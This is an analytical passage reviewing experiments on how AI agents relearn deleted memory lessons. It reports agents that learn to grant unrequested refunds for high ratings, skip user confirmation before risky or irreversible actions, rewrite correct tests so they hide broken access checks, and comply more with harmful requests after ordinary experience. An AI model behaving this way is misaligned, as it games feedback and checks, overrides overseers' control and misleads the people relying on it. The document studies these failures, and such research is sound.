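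The first illness lasts from day 14 to day 23 and the second from day 32 to day 41. Wang and Srivastava compared memories that keep the robot's sightings (records, in this report's terms) with memories that keep only written notes (lessons). The simplest memory, called last-seen, uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen an object, most recent first, and the robot searches in that order. Two other memories let a language model read the sightings, with or without notes. The last two store only notes, which a language model revises each night. One of these is a variant of Zhang and colleagues' playbook.

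If a memory retains something from the first illness, the robot should do less badly on the first day of the second. The table gives the drop that day, in percentage points, in how often the robot tried the right room first, from the same memory's average over the previous four days. It covers 14 objects that change rooms during an illness, in three households.

| Memory | Fall on day 14 | Fall on day 32 |
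|---|---|---|
| Last-seen rule | 59 | 31 |
| Sightings only | 47 | 25 |
| Sightings and notes | 57 | 29 |
| Notes only (list of claims) | 51 | 48 |
| Notes only (playbook) | 66 | 63 |

The three memories with sightings fell about half as far the second time, and the two without sightings fell almost as far as before. Wang and Srivastava then replayed the runs for the memories with sightings, deleting each sighting from the first illness as it arrived. The last-seen rule lost its whole advantage and fell as far on day 32 as on day 14. The other two memories lost part of their advantage.

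Under the last-seen rule, the bedroom stays on the glass's list of rooms after the first illness, below the kitchen. When the glass is missing from the kitchen on day 32, the robot tries the bedroom next. If the sightings have been deleted, the bedroom may not be on the list, and the robot has to find the glass by searching.

It is less clear why the memories that combine sightings with a language model kept part of their advantage even though the sightings from the first illness were gone. Wang and Srivastava point out that the robot often sees a moved object in its new room within hours. A good result on day 32 can therefore come from old sightings or from something the robot saw that morning, and their test only partly separates the two. The comparison also uses only 27 questions on day 14 and 24 on day 32, and Wang and Srivastava treat the result as showing the direction of an effect,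 not its size.

The robot relearned quickly with every memory they tested. In a separate run with ten households, the robot's first choice of room for moved objects was correct only about a third of the time on day 14, but its accuracy recovered before the illness ended. So deleting the sightings from one illness leads the robot to make some wrong guesses at the start of the next, before it relearns the same locations in the household.

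An operator could easily misread this pattern. Suppose they delete the lesson about the glass on day 24, when the resident has recovered, and check the memory every evening for a week. The lesson does not return, because the glass is back in the kitchen and the robot sees nothing to support it. The operator might conclude on day 31 that the deletion has lasted, one day before the evidence resumes. The shop could make the same mistake if it deleted the refund note in a month with hardly any complaints.

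The deletion also differs from what an operator would normally do. Wang and Srivastava removed each sighting on arrival, so the memory had little chance to build anything on it, and the replay is closer to preventing a lesson than to removing one. A cleanup on day 24 would have come after ten nights of revisions. On the last night of the ten-household run, a week after the recovery, the note-writing memories still contained 426 notes placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of these notes mentioned that anybody had been ill.

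Wang and Srivastava also tested adding a lesson instead of deleting one. On the night before the illness began, they added news of it to the memory that held both sightings and notes. The model correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later nightly update dropped the cause from the notes. The robot sees glasses, laptops and people in rooms but never the illness itself, so its observations gave the model little reason to keep that word. The memory's limit of 16 notes may also have contributed, because each new observation competes with the old notes for space. A true and useful lesson thus disappeared without anyone deleting it, while the locations that the household kept demonstrating were easy to relearn.

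### How much new experience brings the old behaviour back

Neither study varies the amount of new evidence after a deletion, but an experiment with games comes closer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had pairs of agents play a trust game for up to 500 rounds. In each round, each agent earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but an agent can earn more in a single round by not cooperating when its partner does. The agents know that another round will almost certainly follow, and they can read the choices from a fixed number of past rounds.

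Most of the models cooperated less when they could read more of the past. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time with two rounds visible and under 10% with 80. To find out whether the length of the history or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest X with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, in percent. The final row is for agents that saw two real rounds and nothing else.

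| Real rounds visible (X) | Gemma-3 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3 | Llama-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 31.9 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 37.9 |
| 10 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| 20 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 30.1 |
| 80 (nothing replaced) | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
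| 2, no older rounds shown | 51.2 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 37.8 |

With two real rounds, four of the five models cooperated far more than with the full real history. These four lost roughly half of the improvement once the agents could see 10 to 20 real rounds, and most of it at 40. Mistral-7B changed much less. The averages for Llama-3.3-70B are uncertain because its three runs at X = 10 and at X = 40 differed widely.

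The last row separates the effect of deleting bad records from that of adding good ones. Hiding all but the last two rounds raised Gemma's cooperation from about 10% to 51%, and replacing the hidden rounds with invented cooperative ones raised it to 84%. The shop could similarly replace the old refund conversations with examples of complaints that ended well without a refund. On these figures, that might change the agent's behaviour more than just deleting them would.

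The number of real rounds is an imperfect measure of how much evidence an agent needs, because the same two agents produce those rounds as they play, so their content changes with X. When only two rounds are visible, a betrayal drops out of view after two rounds, and the partner has little time to retaliate. When 40 are visible, the betrayal stays in view for 40 rounds and can provoke retaliation, which then stays in view as well. The figures therefore reflect the same kind of loop as the one between the refund note and the refunds.

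Liu and colleagues also replaced the history again before every round, as an operator would by cleaning the memory continually. After a single cleanup, each new round would push one invented round out of the window, and after 40 rounds half of the visible history would be real. Judging by the table, most of the benefit could be gone by then. It may last longer, however, because agents that start with a friendly history would produce friendlier rounds than those in the experiment's baseline.

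The baseline games offer some evidence about a complete wipe, since every game starts with no history. When Gemma's agents could see 80 rounds, they earned an average of 5.19 points per round over the whole game. The average rises to 6.32 if each round is given 1% less weight than the one before. So the agents earned more near the beginning and then drifted toward the 4 points that two uncooperative players receive. Wiping their history halfway through would probably have returned them to the start of the same decline.

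A model's response to evidence can depend on whether it reasons in writing first. Liu and colleagues repeated the games without asking the models to write out their reasoning before each choice. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. The researchers observed that the written reasoning often listed past betrayals, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. An agent that reviews its conversations every evening and writes down what it learned does something similar, so it may be more likely to relearn a deleted lesson than one that moves straight to its next task.

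### How long a follow-up would have to run

In all three studies, deleting or replacing the lesson changed behaviour as soon as the agent acted on the edited memory. None of them let the same agent continue after a single edit for long enough to see whether the lesson came back. The five island runs for each task lasted an hour each and repeated the test on the same edited memory. If the chance of rediscovering rock-shattering is 2/13 per hour, there is a 43% chance that none of five such runs contains a rediscovery. Even if one or two runs had contained a rediscovery, the median could still have been two towers. The drop from six towers to two is therefore consistent with both a deletion that lasts and one that wears off within a day.

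Letting the edited agent continue would show whether this lesson returns. At the same hourly chance, the run would need 18 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the technique return, or about 35 hours if the true hourly chance is 8%, as the long runs suggest. The jump throw, at 2% to 2.5% an hour, would take five or six days unless the agent had a task that called for it. Cloos and colleagues estimate that all their runs, which total well over a thousand hours of agent time, cost about $8,000, so following one edited agent for two days should cost a few hundred dollars.

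The experimenter would have to erase the lesson from the scripts as well as the two memory files, then search the whole folder after every hourly reset for any mention of cubes that come from the rock. An unedited copy of the agent should run over the same hours, as the sham did in Li's simulation.

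## Experiments that delete an agent's working record during a task

Discoveries on the island are rare, so seeing rock-shattering return there could take a day or more. By contrast, a coding agent that loses the contents of a file can reopen the file within seconds, so researchers can delete part of its working record and watch the same agent continue the task.

Studies that delete an agent's working record during a task remove reasoning or tool outputs, not lessons. The software keeps a record of the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs, and resends all of it to the model before every step. Developers trim this record to save money and space. The lost material is usually a detail, such as the arguments a function takes, rather than a general rule for later tasks. But as with a deleted lesson that the environment still teaches, the source remains available, so the agent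 can go back to it. In most of these studies, the software also keeps deleting throughout the task, so the agent may lose the detail again after recovering it.

### Deleting reasoning before and after the work is saved

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent partway through office work and let it continue from the same point, either with or without its earlier reasoning. Its actions and their results stayed in the record. Without the earlier reasoning, the agent produced about four times as much new reasoning as it did with it (7,491 against 1,817; the paper does not state the unit). It made about the same number of requests to the model (5.33 against 5.00), so it was reasoning more at each step. Its score was lower, at 0.8146 against 0.8717, which suggests that it rebuilt most of what it had lost.

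The size of both effects is uncertain. In another comparison with the same starting score, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score to 0.6749. When Wang and colleagues deleted a random 5% or 10% of the reasoning, the agent wrote less new reasoning than it did with the full record. The average numbers of requests are multiples of one third, which suggests only three runs per condition.

Keeping only the latest piece of reasoning preserved the full score of 0.8717. The agent had probably carried its earlier conclusions forward into that piece, so it did not need to derive them again.

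Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, however, deleting its reasoning left the score at exactly 0.7587, although the amount of new reasoning still rose from 1,289 to 3,222. The code contained the decisions that the deleted reasoning had led to, so the agent could read them there. It still had to work out some of the thinking behind them, which may be why it wrote two and a half times as much. A simpler possible explanation for the identical scores is that the code already determined the result that the test graded, so later reasoning could not change the score.

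Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern at 265 points in agents' runs where the software could trim the reasoning. When a plan or conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later derived something again, reasoned further or replanned in 67.3% of cases. When the agent had already put it into code, files or tool outputs, it did so in 36.2%. Within the same task, the difference was 19.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 37, so the true effect could be small.

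This matters for lessons because an agent can relearn a deleted lesson from its own work. Suppose the refund note had led the shop's agent to save a reply template that opens with a refund. The operator deletes the note and finds no copies in the memory system, but the template is still in the shop's files. When the agent next opens the template, it may take the refund for shop policy and write the note again, even if no customer has left a rating since. The files an agent has written are therefore part of the environment it learns from, and the operator has to search them too.

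### Deleting the record of a software agent

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,400 runs on 100 real software bugs. The experiment used two agents with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, while Trae agent also has a file viewer and an editor. An agent solved a task if its fix passed hidden tests. Each run could last up to 200 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the tool use that follows.

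The researchers deleted reasoning, tool outputs or both, at rates from 25% to 100%. Deleting both also removed the tool calls. They either replaced the chosen content of whole turns with a short notice or removed random words and word fragments within every turn. They did this either after a delay of two turns or immediately, before the model could read the output of its last command. The table shows the results at 100% deletion. Run length is the change in the median number of turns, and "limit" means that the median run used all 200 turns.

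| Deleted | When | Mini-SWE-agent: solved | Mini-SWE-agent: run length | Trae agent: solved | Trae agent: run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72.6 | 31.5 turns | 74.6 | 42.5 turns |
| Reasoning | After two turns | 74 | +11% | 72 | −4% |
| Reasoning | Immediately | 75 | +105% | 77 | +35% |
| Tool outputs | After two turns | 69 | +19% | 70 | +73% |
| Tool outputs | Immediately | 14 | +476% | 0 | limit |
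| Both | After two turns | 59 | +98% | 43 | limit |
| Both | Immediately | 2 | +433% | 0 | limit |

Losing every tool output after a two-turn delay made no statistically significant difference to the number of tasks either agent solved. But Trae agent's runs became much longer, partly because it kept rereading the same files. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted a read as a repeat if at least 80% of its lines had appeared in an earlier read. Repeats made up 9% of Trae agent's reads when it had a full record, and 4.6 times that share when it lost its tool outputs after two turns.

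The software chose at random which turns to delete, so the researchers could compare how often an agent reread deleted and surviving outputs within the same runs. This comparison separates the effect of deletion from that of longer runs, which could also make an agent reread everything more often. When the researchers deleted half of the tool outputs after two turns, Trae agent later reread 27% of the deleted file contents and 9% of those it still had. It reread the surviving contents no more often than in the undisturbed runs, so the extra reading was an attempt to replace what was missing.

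By this measure, Trae agent therefore never went back for nearly three quarters of the deleted contents, though the measure misses information that returns in a different form. The agent probably no longer needed many of those contents.

The delay seems to have helped because the agents could act on an output before losing it. In the undisturbed runs, Mini-SWE-agent usually edited a file one turn after last reading it, and Trae agent usually did so four turns after. A two-turn delay would keep the last reading available for 68% of Mini-SWE-agent's edits and 40% of Trae agent's. After an edit, the file holds the result, as it did in the office experiment. Mini-SWE-agent's quicker edits may partly explain why it coped better when it lost both reasoning and tool outputs.

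### When an agent looks again and learns nothing

When the software immediately deleted both reasoning and tool outputs, Trae agent requested the same directory listing in all 100 runs until it reached the 200-turn limit. The environment supplied the listing each time, but the software deleted it before the model could read it. The software also deleted each request, so the record contained only notices that something was missing. In the formula for the return time, m / (pq), the supply of evidence p was high, but the chance q that the agent took it in was zero, so the information could never return.

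Trae agent's share of repeated reads in these runs was 10.6 times the baseline, the highest in the study. Counting repeated reads measures how often an agent tries to recover something, so an experimenter also has to check whether the agent uses what it read. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks without any tool outputs, but this is not evidence of recovery either. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues mention the bug descriptions and fixes memorised in training as possible sources of the solutions.

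Wang and colleagues hid an error message that an agent had already received. In all nine cases, the agent ran a command again and got the same error. When the message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine cases. The lost information returned in one step because the agent needed only a single observation and could produce it at any time.

Trae agent's runs with delayed deletion of both parts fall in between. The agent could read each file, but two turns later it lost both the contents and the record of having read it. It still solved 43 tasks, although 92 of the 100 runs reached the limit. If an operator repeatedly deletes a lesson that the environment quickly restores, the agent might similarly spend much of its time relearning it.

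Deleting part of every tool output could be worse than deleting some outputs entirely. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues immediately removed a random half of the text in every tool output, Trae agent solved 29 tasks, compared with 73 when they removed half of the outputs entirely. Based on the transcripts, they suggest that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them, but they have not established that this caused the worse result.

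### Extra cost as a sign of re-derivation

If an agent can recover whatever it loses, its results may stay the same while it does more work. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured this extra work in a simulated planning problem. An agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks, some of which had to wait for other tasks or for a shared resource. The software cut the record to a fifth of its length by dropping the oldest turns. With the shortened record, GPT-5.5 made 63.9 lookups per run, up from 21.0. The share of tasks it completed went from 80% to 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. It could make several lookups in one turn, so the extra lookups fit within the 24-turn limit.

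In a test with a DeepSeek model, Liu also restored some of the lost facts. Some of these, such as the order of the tasks, were still available from the environment. Restoring them cut total tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8, slightly fewer than with a full record. Other facts, such as the reason an earlier attempt had failed, existed only in the record. Restoring those only reduced calls to 69.0 but raised completion from 66% to 78%. So the agent made most of the extra calls to look up facts that were still in the environment, and some of the drop in completion came from losing facts that were only in the record.

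Extra lookups can keep the completion rate up only while the agent has turns to spare. With a full record, the DeepSeek model made 22.2 lookups and completed 83% of the tasks. When Liu cut the record to a tenth, the model made 63.2 lookups and completed only 66%. An operator who tracks only completed tasks would notice the deletion after this larger cut, although the agent was already doing extra work after the milder one.

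Cost is a less reliable sign that an agent is recovering deleted information than the number of lookups. Many providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it matches the beginning of the previous one, so deleting an old turn means paying full price for everything after it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimate that delayed deletion of reasoning raised costs by 5% to 48% under such pricing, even though the agents did not consistently reread more or take more turns. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found a similar mismatch in actual bills for Claude Code. Their most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens from tool outputs but raised the cost by 6.8%. They attribute such results partly to the pricing and partly to agents that search again or take extra steps. Conversely, when Trae agent listed directories endlessly, it used only about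 half as many tokens as in a normal run, because its record stayed so short.

Deletion can also reduce an agent's token use without hurting its performance. When Wang and colleagues deleted all reasoning after every step on 80 complete tasks, the agent used 62.9% fewer tokens and its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Much of the old reasoning was evidently unnecessary or even harmful on those tasks. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Liu found no increase in lookups after cutting the record, and suggests that the agent could see what it needed while carrying out its normal actions. But the agent failed about 90% of the tasks there even with a full record, so the test provides little evidence.

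A fault in Claude Code had a similar effect on real users. According to Anthropic, a change released on 26 March 2026 was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Neither account measures how much work Claude repeated.

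In the shop, an agent that has lost its refund note might try an apology, then a voucher, and then a refund if the customer is still unhappy. The ratings could stay high and the notes file empty while the average conversation grew from two replies to four. To catch this kind of re-derivation, an operator should record how many replies the agent needs and what it offers in each, as well as the final rating.

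### A cleared memory fills up again

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) point out in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* that clearing an agent's memory does not show how the agent behaves without one if it keeps storing what it sees. They tested a robot whose memory holds its latest 30 observations and an "anchor" from earlier in the task, stored as numerical data rather than text. The robot had to swap two identical-looking blocks among three trays, so it needed to remember where each block had started.

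After the researchers cleared the memory, the robot stored a new anchor and a new set of recent observations. By the time the researchers were ready to restore the old contents, only the anchor still differed from what the robot would have had without the interruption. Yet the robot succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes with the refilled memory, compared with 20 when they put the original anchor back and 26 when they left the memory alone. The robot could observe the current scene again, but not the starting position of the blocks.

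The same problem affects any attempt to measure how the shop's agent behaves without its refund note. Suppose the operator deletes the note and averages the agent's behaviour over the next 100 conversations. By the earlier estimate, the note would be present for 80% of that period, so the average would mostly describe an agent that had relearned the lesson. To avoid this, the operator would have to stop the agent from writing to memory during the test or delete the note again before every conversation.

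## Long runs from an empty memory: how fast the same feedback teaches the same lesson

A language agent with a wiped memory is in much the same position as a newly installed one, because both run on the same model, start with an empty notes file, and serve the same users. If new agents in an online shop usually start giving too many refunds within 60 conversations, an agent wiped in that shop should take about as long to start again. Experiments that begin with an empty memory can therefore indicate how long a deleted lesson takes to return, even though nobody deletes anything in them.

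### When a first run predicts a second

This reasoning, also used in the estimate for rock-shattering on the island, works only if the wiped agent and the new agent are interchangeable. If the tasks and feedback come from the same source as before, the time to learn a lesson has the same distribution for both agents. The actual times will still differ because the customers and the model's replies vary from run to run.

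Residue, such as an old reply template that opens with a refund, makes the wiped agent relearn faster. The environment may also have changed, sometimes because of the agent. Customers who received refunds last month may now ask for them, which would speed up relearning. But a coding agent may already have repaired every outdated test in a project, leaving few examples to teach a wiped agent that tests need updating.

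After a partial deletion, the remaining notes can affect what the agent writes next. In *The Memory Trap*, users told agents not to ask for confirmation during small chores, and the researchers measured how often the resulting notes led to unsafe actions on later tasks. When the memory file already contained about 2,300 characters on unrelated topics such as gardening, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer general rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Three other Claude models showed no comparable drop. Leftover notes could therefore slow a lesson's return in some models but not in others.

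Operators are also more likely to wipe agents that learned a bad lesson quickly. Suppose an agent takes 60 conversations on average to learn the lesson, with the same chance of learning it in each, and operators inspect their agents after 60. Agents that have learned the lesson by then took 25 conversations on average. An operator who expected the lesson to return in 25 conversations might decide too early that the wipe had worked if the lesson was still absent 50 conversations after it.

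### An agent that learns to give refunds

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran an experiment very similar to the invented shop. A customer-service agent with no experience went through 100 rounds of requests. The model behind it, Qwen2.5-72B, also played the customers, who described a problem with an order or asked about a policy but were not allowed to ask outright for a refund, return or exchange. The agent wrote a reply and chose an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund. An evaluator scored the reply and commented on it, and the software stored both in the agent's memory. With each new request, the agent received examples of past successes and failures and the success rate of each action.

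Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test requests and measured how often it responded inappropriately. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. If that explanation is right, the agent needed about one such observation to write the lesson to memory, and it took so long to learn because such observations were rare.

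The success rates may explain how a single refund could matter so much. An action that the agent has tried once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. If the agent had given few refunds before and saw only the rates, not the number of cases, one well-rated refund could look better than an explanation that had worked 40 times out of 50. A poor rating for the first refund could equally have led the agent to avoid refunds, as in the hot stove effect, so what a wiped agent learns next could depend on one customer's mood.

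This agent's preference can come from its stored cases and a number that summarises them, so its memory need not contain a refund note to delete. If an operator reset the number but kept the cases, the software could presumably recalculate the same number before the next request.

One run gives only a rough estimate of how long a wiped agent would take to relearn the lesson. If the chance of learning is the same in every round, a single wait of 60 rounds gives a 95% confidence interval of 16 to about 2,400 rounds for the true average. Ten runs that averaged 60 rounds would narrow the interval to between 35 and 125. It is also unclear how sudden the change was, because an appendix to the study describes the preference for refunds as developing gradually.

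It is also unclear how often refunds earned high ratings, which an operator would need to know to apply the result elsewhere. Shao and colleagues print evaluator instructions only for a different test, in which a customer rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone.

### How ratings alone can produce the lesson

Shao and colleagues also tested what agents do when the stored ratings strongly favour one action. They wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case the agent had six experiences in memory, three successes and three failures, and then received a new request. Without memory, none of the seven models they tested responded inappropriately.

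In one service case, refunds had a success rate of 99.5% and policy explanations 2%. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. It justified this by citing the success rates and the record of an earlier customer who had asked about returns, received an unrequested refund, and given a score of 99 out of 100. The agent's prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the records showed that refunds usually achieved this, but nothing in the memory instructed the agent to give them.

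The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field led to an inappropriate response in one run.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
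| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

A language model judged the responses, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. Every model failed at least eight of the ten service cases, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the financial ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that requests involving physical danger or crime activate a model's safety training more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to go to the emergency room, and noted that this advice had earned low satisfaction before. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing to a user with the same injury. Unnecessary refunds put nobody in danger, so safety training may do little to stop an agent from learning to give them again.

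The medical case also shows how ratings can mislead in the same direction every time. Patients who went to hospital and turned out to be fine complained about the cost and the wait. As Shao and colleagues point out, patients who suffer severe harm after false reassurance often cannot leave a rating. Wiping the memory would not correct this, because the new ratings would have the same gap.

These cases test how an agent's records affect its behaviour. They do not show how quickly an agent would collect such one-sided records, and the success rates are probably more extreme than in a real shop.

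### Side effects of ordinary work

Some unwanted changes arise even when the feedback rewards only good work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its strategies over three rounds of work on 50 ordinary software problems. With the resulting memory, its success rate on a set of 50 problems rose from 46% to 60%, but its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The memory may not be the only cause, because the new prompt also included an invitation to use strategies from earlier successes, which could by itself have made the model more willing to comply.

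Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of side effect more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their research group also ran the tests with corrupted lessons. In the new study, agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and the researchers then gave them harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that agents carried out with one of the two memory systems, which kept learning as the agent worked and retrieved the three most relevant pieces of experience at each step. The control replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length.

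| Model | Web: before | Web: after | Web: control | Household: before | Household: after | Household: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

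All five models carried out more harmful instructions after gaining experience. The control stayed within four points of the original rate, so a longer prompt does not explain most of the increase. The change for Qwen3-235B in the household is too small to mean much, because the control changed some models' rates by as much.

In the household, Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety test every 20 steps with seven models. The rate of unsafe responses rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. They report that safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, although they give 800 steps as the maximum in their list of limitations.

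Wiping the memory would presumably return each agent to its rate of unsafe responses before the harmless tasks, and doing similar tasks again would raise that rate. The sharp early rise suggests that the increase would come early in the new run. The limit of three retrieved entries may explain both the early rise and the plateau. Once the memory holds three relevant entries for most tasks, adding more changes which ones the agent sees but not how many. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o retrieve more entries at once, its rate of unsafe responses did increase.

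The effect was also fairly similar in size with the second memory system, which extracted procedures from a fixed set of past tasks and then stopped learning. On the web test, each of the five models in the table ended within three points of its result with the first system, so the effect does not seem to depend on one particular set of notes. Deleting a few entries would probably achieve little, because the agent would retrieve others with much the same influence.

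Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either generic steps, such as opening something and placing an object in it, or steps that are harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had instead mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete harmful tasks it had previously failed for technical reasons. Part of the increase in unsafe responses therefore reflects greater competence, not a weaker tendency to refuse.

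An agent that also receives harmful requests may learn differently. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory of an agent running on GPT-4o. When this experience included only tasks the agent had carried out, its rate of unsafe responses kept rising. When it included refusals, even alongside completed tasks, the rate rose much less, but the agent also succeeded at fewer harmless tasks. The same agent could therefore settle at a different rate of unsafe responses after a wipe if the mix of requests had changed or if it happened to refuse more of the harmful ones.

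### How often one remark becomes a rule

The agents in these runs gathered experience over many tasks. *The Memory Trap* instead repeats a single short interaction many times, each time with an empty memory, so it measures more directly how often one event leads to the same lesson.

The researchers combined 20 small coding chores with six ways of telling the agent not to ask for confirmation, for a total of 120 sessions per model. In one session, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The agent asked whether to proceed, and the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent wrote in its notes that the user did not want to be asked before actions such as deletions.

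Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions. If an agent writes a note after every such remark, and each note has the same chance of stating a rule, a wiped agent would need one or two remarks on average to write the rule again. GPT-5.6, whose notes stated a standing rule 15% of the time, would need about seven. Agents in ordinary use may need more remarks, because the experiment's instructions told the models to keep a note about the user.

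Deleting this lesson also restores the evidence for it. While the note is in memory, the agent does not ask for confirmation, so the user has no reason to object. Without the note, the agent asks again, and a user who was annoyed the first time will probably object again. The lesson may therefore return the first time the agent wants confirmation for a task. Deleting the refund note, by contrast, reduces the evidence for that lesson.

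A different remark can also bring the habit back. In another 120 sessions per model, the user told the agent only to prioritise speed on the current task. The Claude models wrote 575 notes in their 600 sessions, and only 32 tied the priority to that task. The researchers then tested the notes on high-stakes coding tasks in which an optional check would have revealed a problem. Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check 72% of the time with the notes about speed and 66% of the time with the notes about confirmation. If an operator deleted a note about confirmation and then watched only for similar wording, they could overlook a new note about speed that had the same effect.

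Narrow wording does not make a note safe either. A model judge rated each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Notes in the lower three levels still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those in the highest. So the unsafe behaviour could return even if the new note looked narrower than the deleted one.

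Most notes from all five models stated standing rules, but the models differed greatly in how they acted on them. With notes about confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both models did so in less than 1% of episodes. On tasks where the agent should have consulted the user, the rates with notes were about 39% for Sonnet 5, 16% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5.

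The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose failures and scripted the chores that came before them. They acknowledge that their results do not measure how often such failures occur in deployment. Users may also state the preference less clearly than in the scripts, or remind the agent to be careful when a task is important.

### From one session to fifteen

Another experiment in *The Memory Trap* varied how much experience the agent had before the evaluation. Agents repaired outdated tests for small software functions whose code was correct and locked against changes, so updating the test was always the right repair. Each agent kept a note across its sessions. The researchers then gave the agents 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked code contained a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent changed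 the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

| Model | No memory | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 54.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

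Both Sonnet models hid the fault in more than half of the runs after one session. Opus 4.7 showed no change after one session but a large one after five. If these three models lost their memory and received the same kind of repair work, most of the behaviour could return within one to five sessions. The lesson had little effect on Fable 5 even after 15 sessions.

The sessions were unusually consistent, because the code was always right and the test was always outdated. In a real project, some tests fail because the code is wrong, and an agent that noticed those cases would have evidence against the rule. It would probably either learn the rule more slowly or learn a more accurate version of it.

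The results for Opus 4.8 are erratic, with a higher rate after ten sessions than after 15. Each average comes from only six notes, so a few unusual ones can change it considerably. The 41% after ten sessions could mean that all six notes had a moderate effect, or that two or three had a strong effect and the rest had almost none. In the second case, some wiped agents would relearn the habit and others would not, even after the same number of sessions.

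The fraud check has separate results for each of the six Sonnet 5 notes, which came from six different series of ten repair sessions. All six notes led the agent to rewrite a correct test. This suggests that the lesson arises regularly, but at 95% confidence, the chance that another series would have the same result could be as low as 54%. The researchers also chose this case as an illustration. Across all 50 cases, the same notes led the agent to hide the fault 82% of the time.

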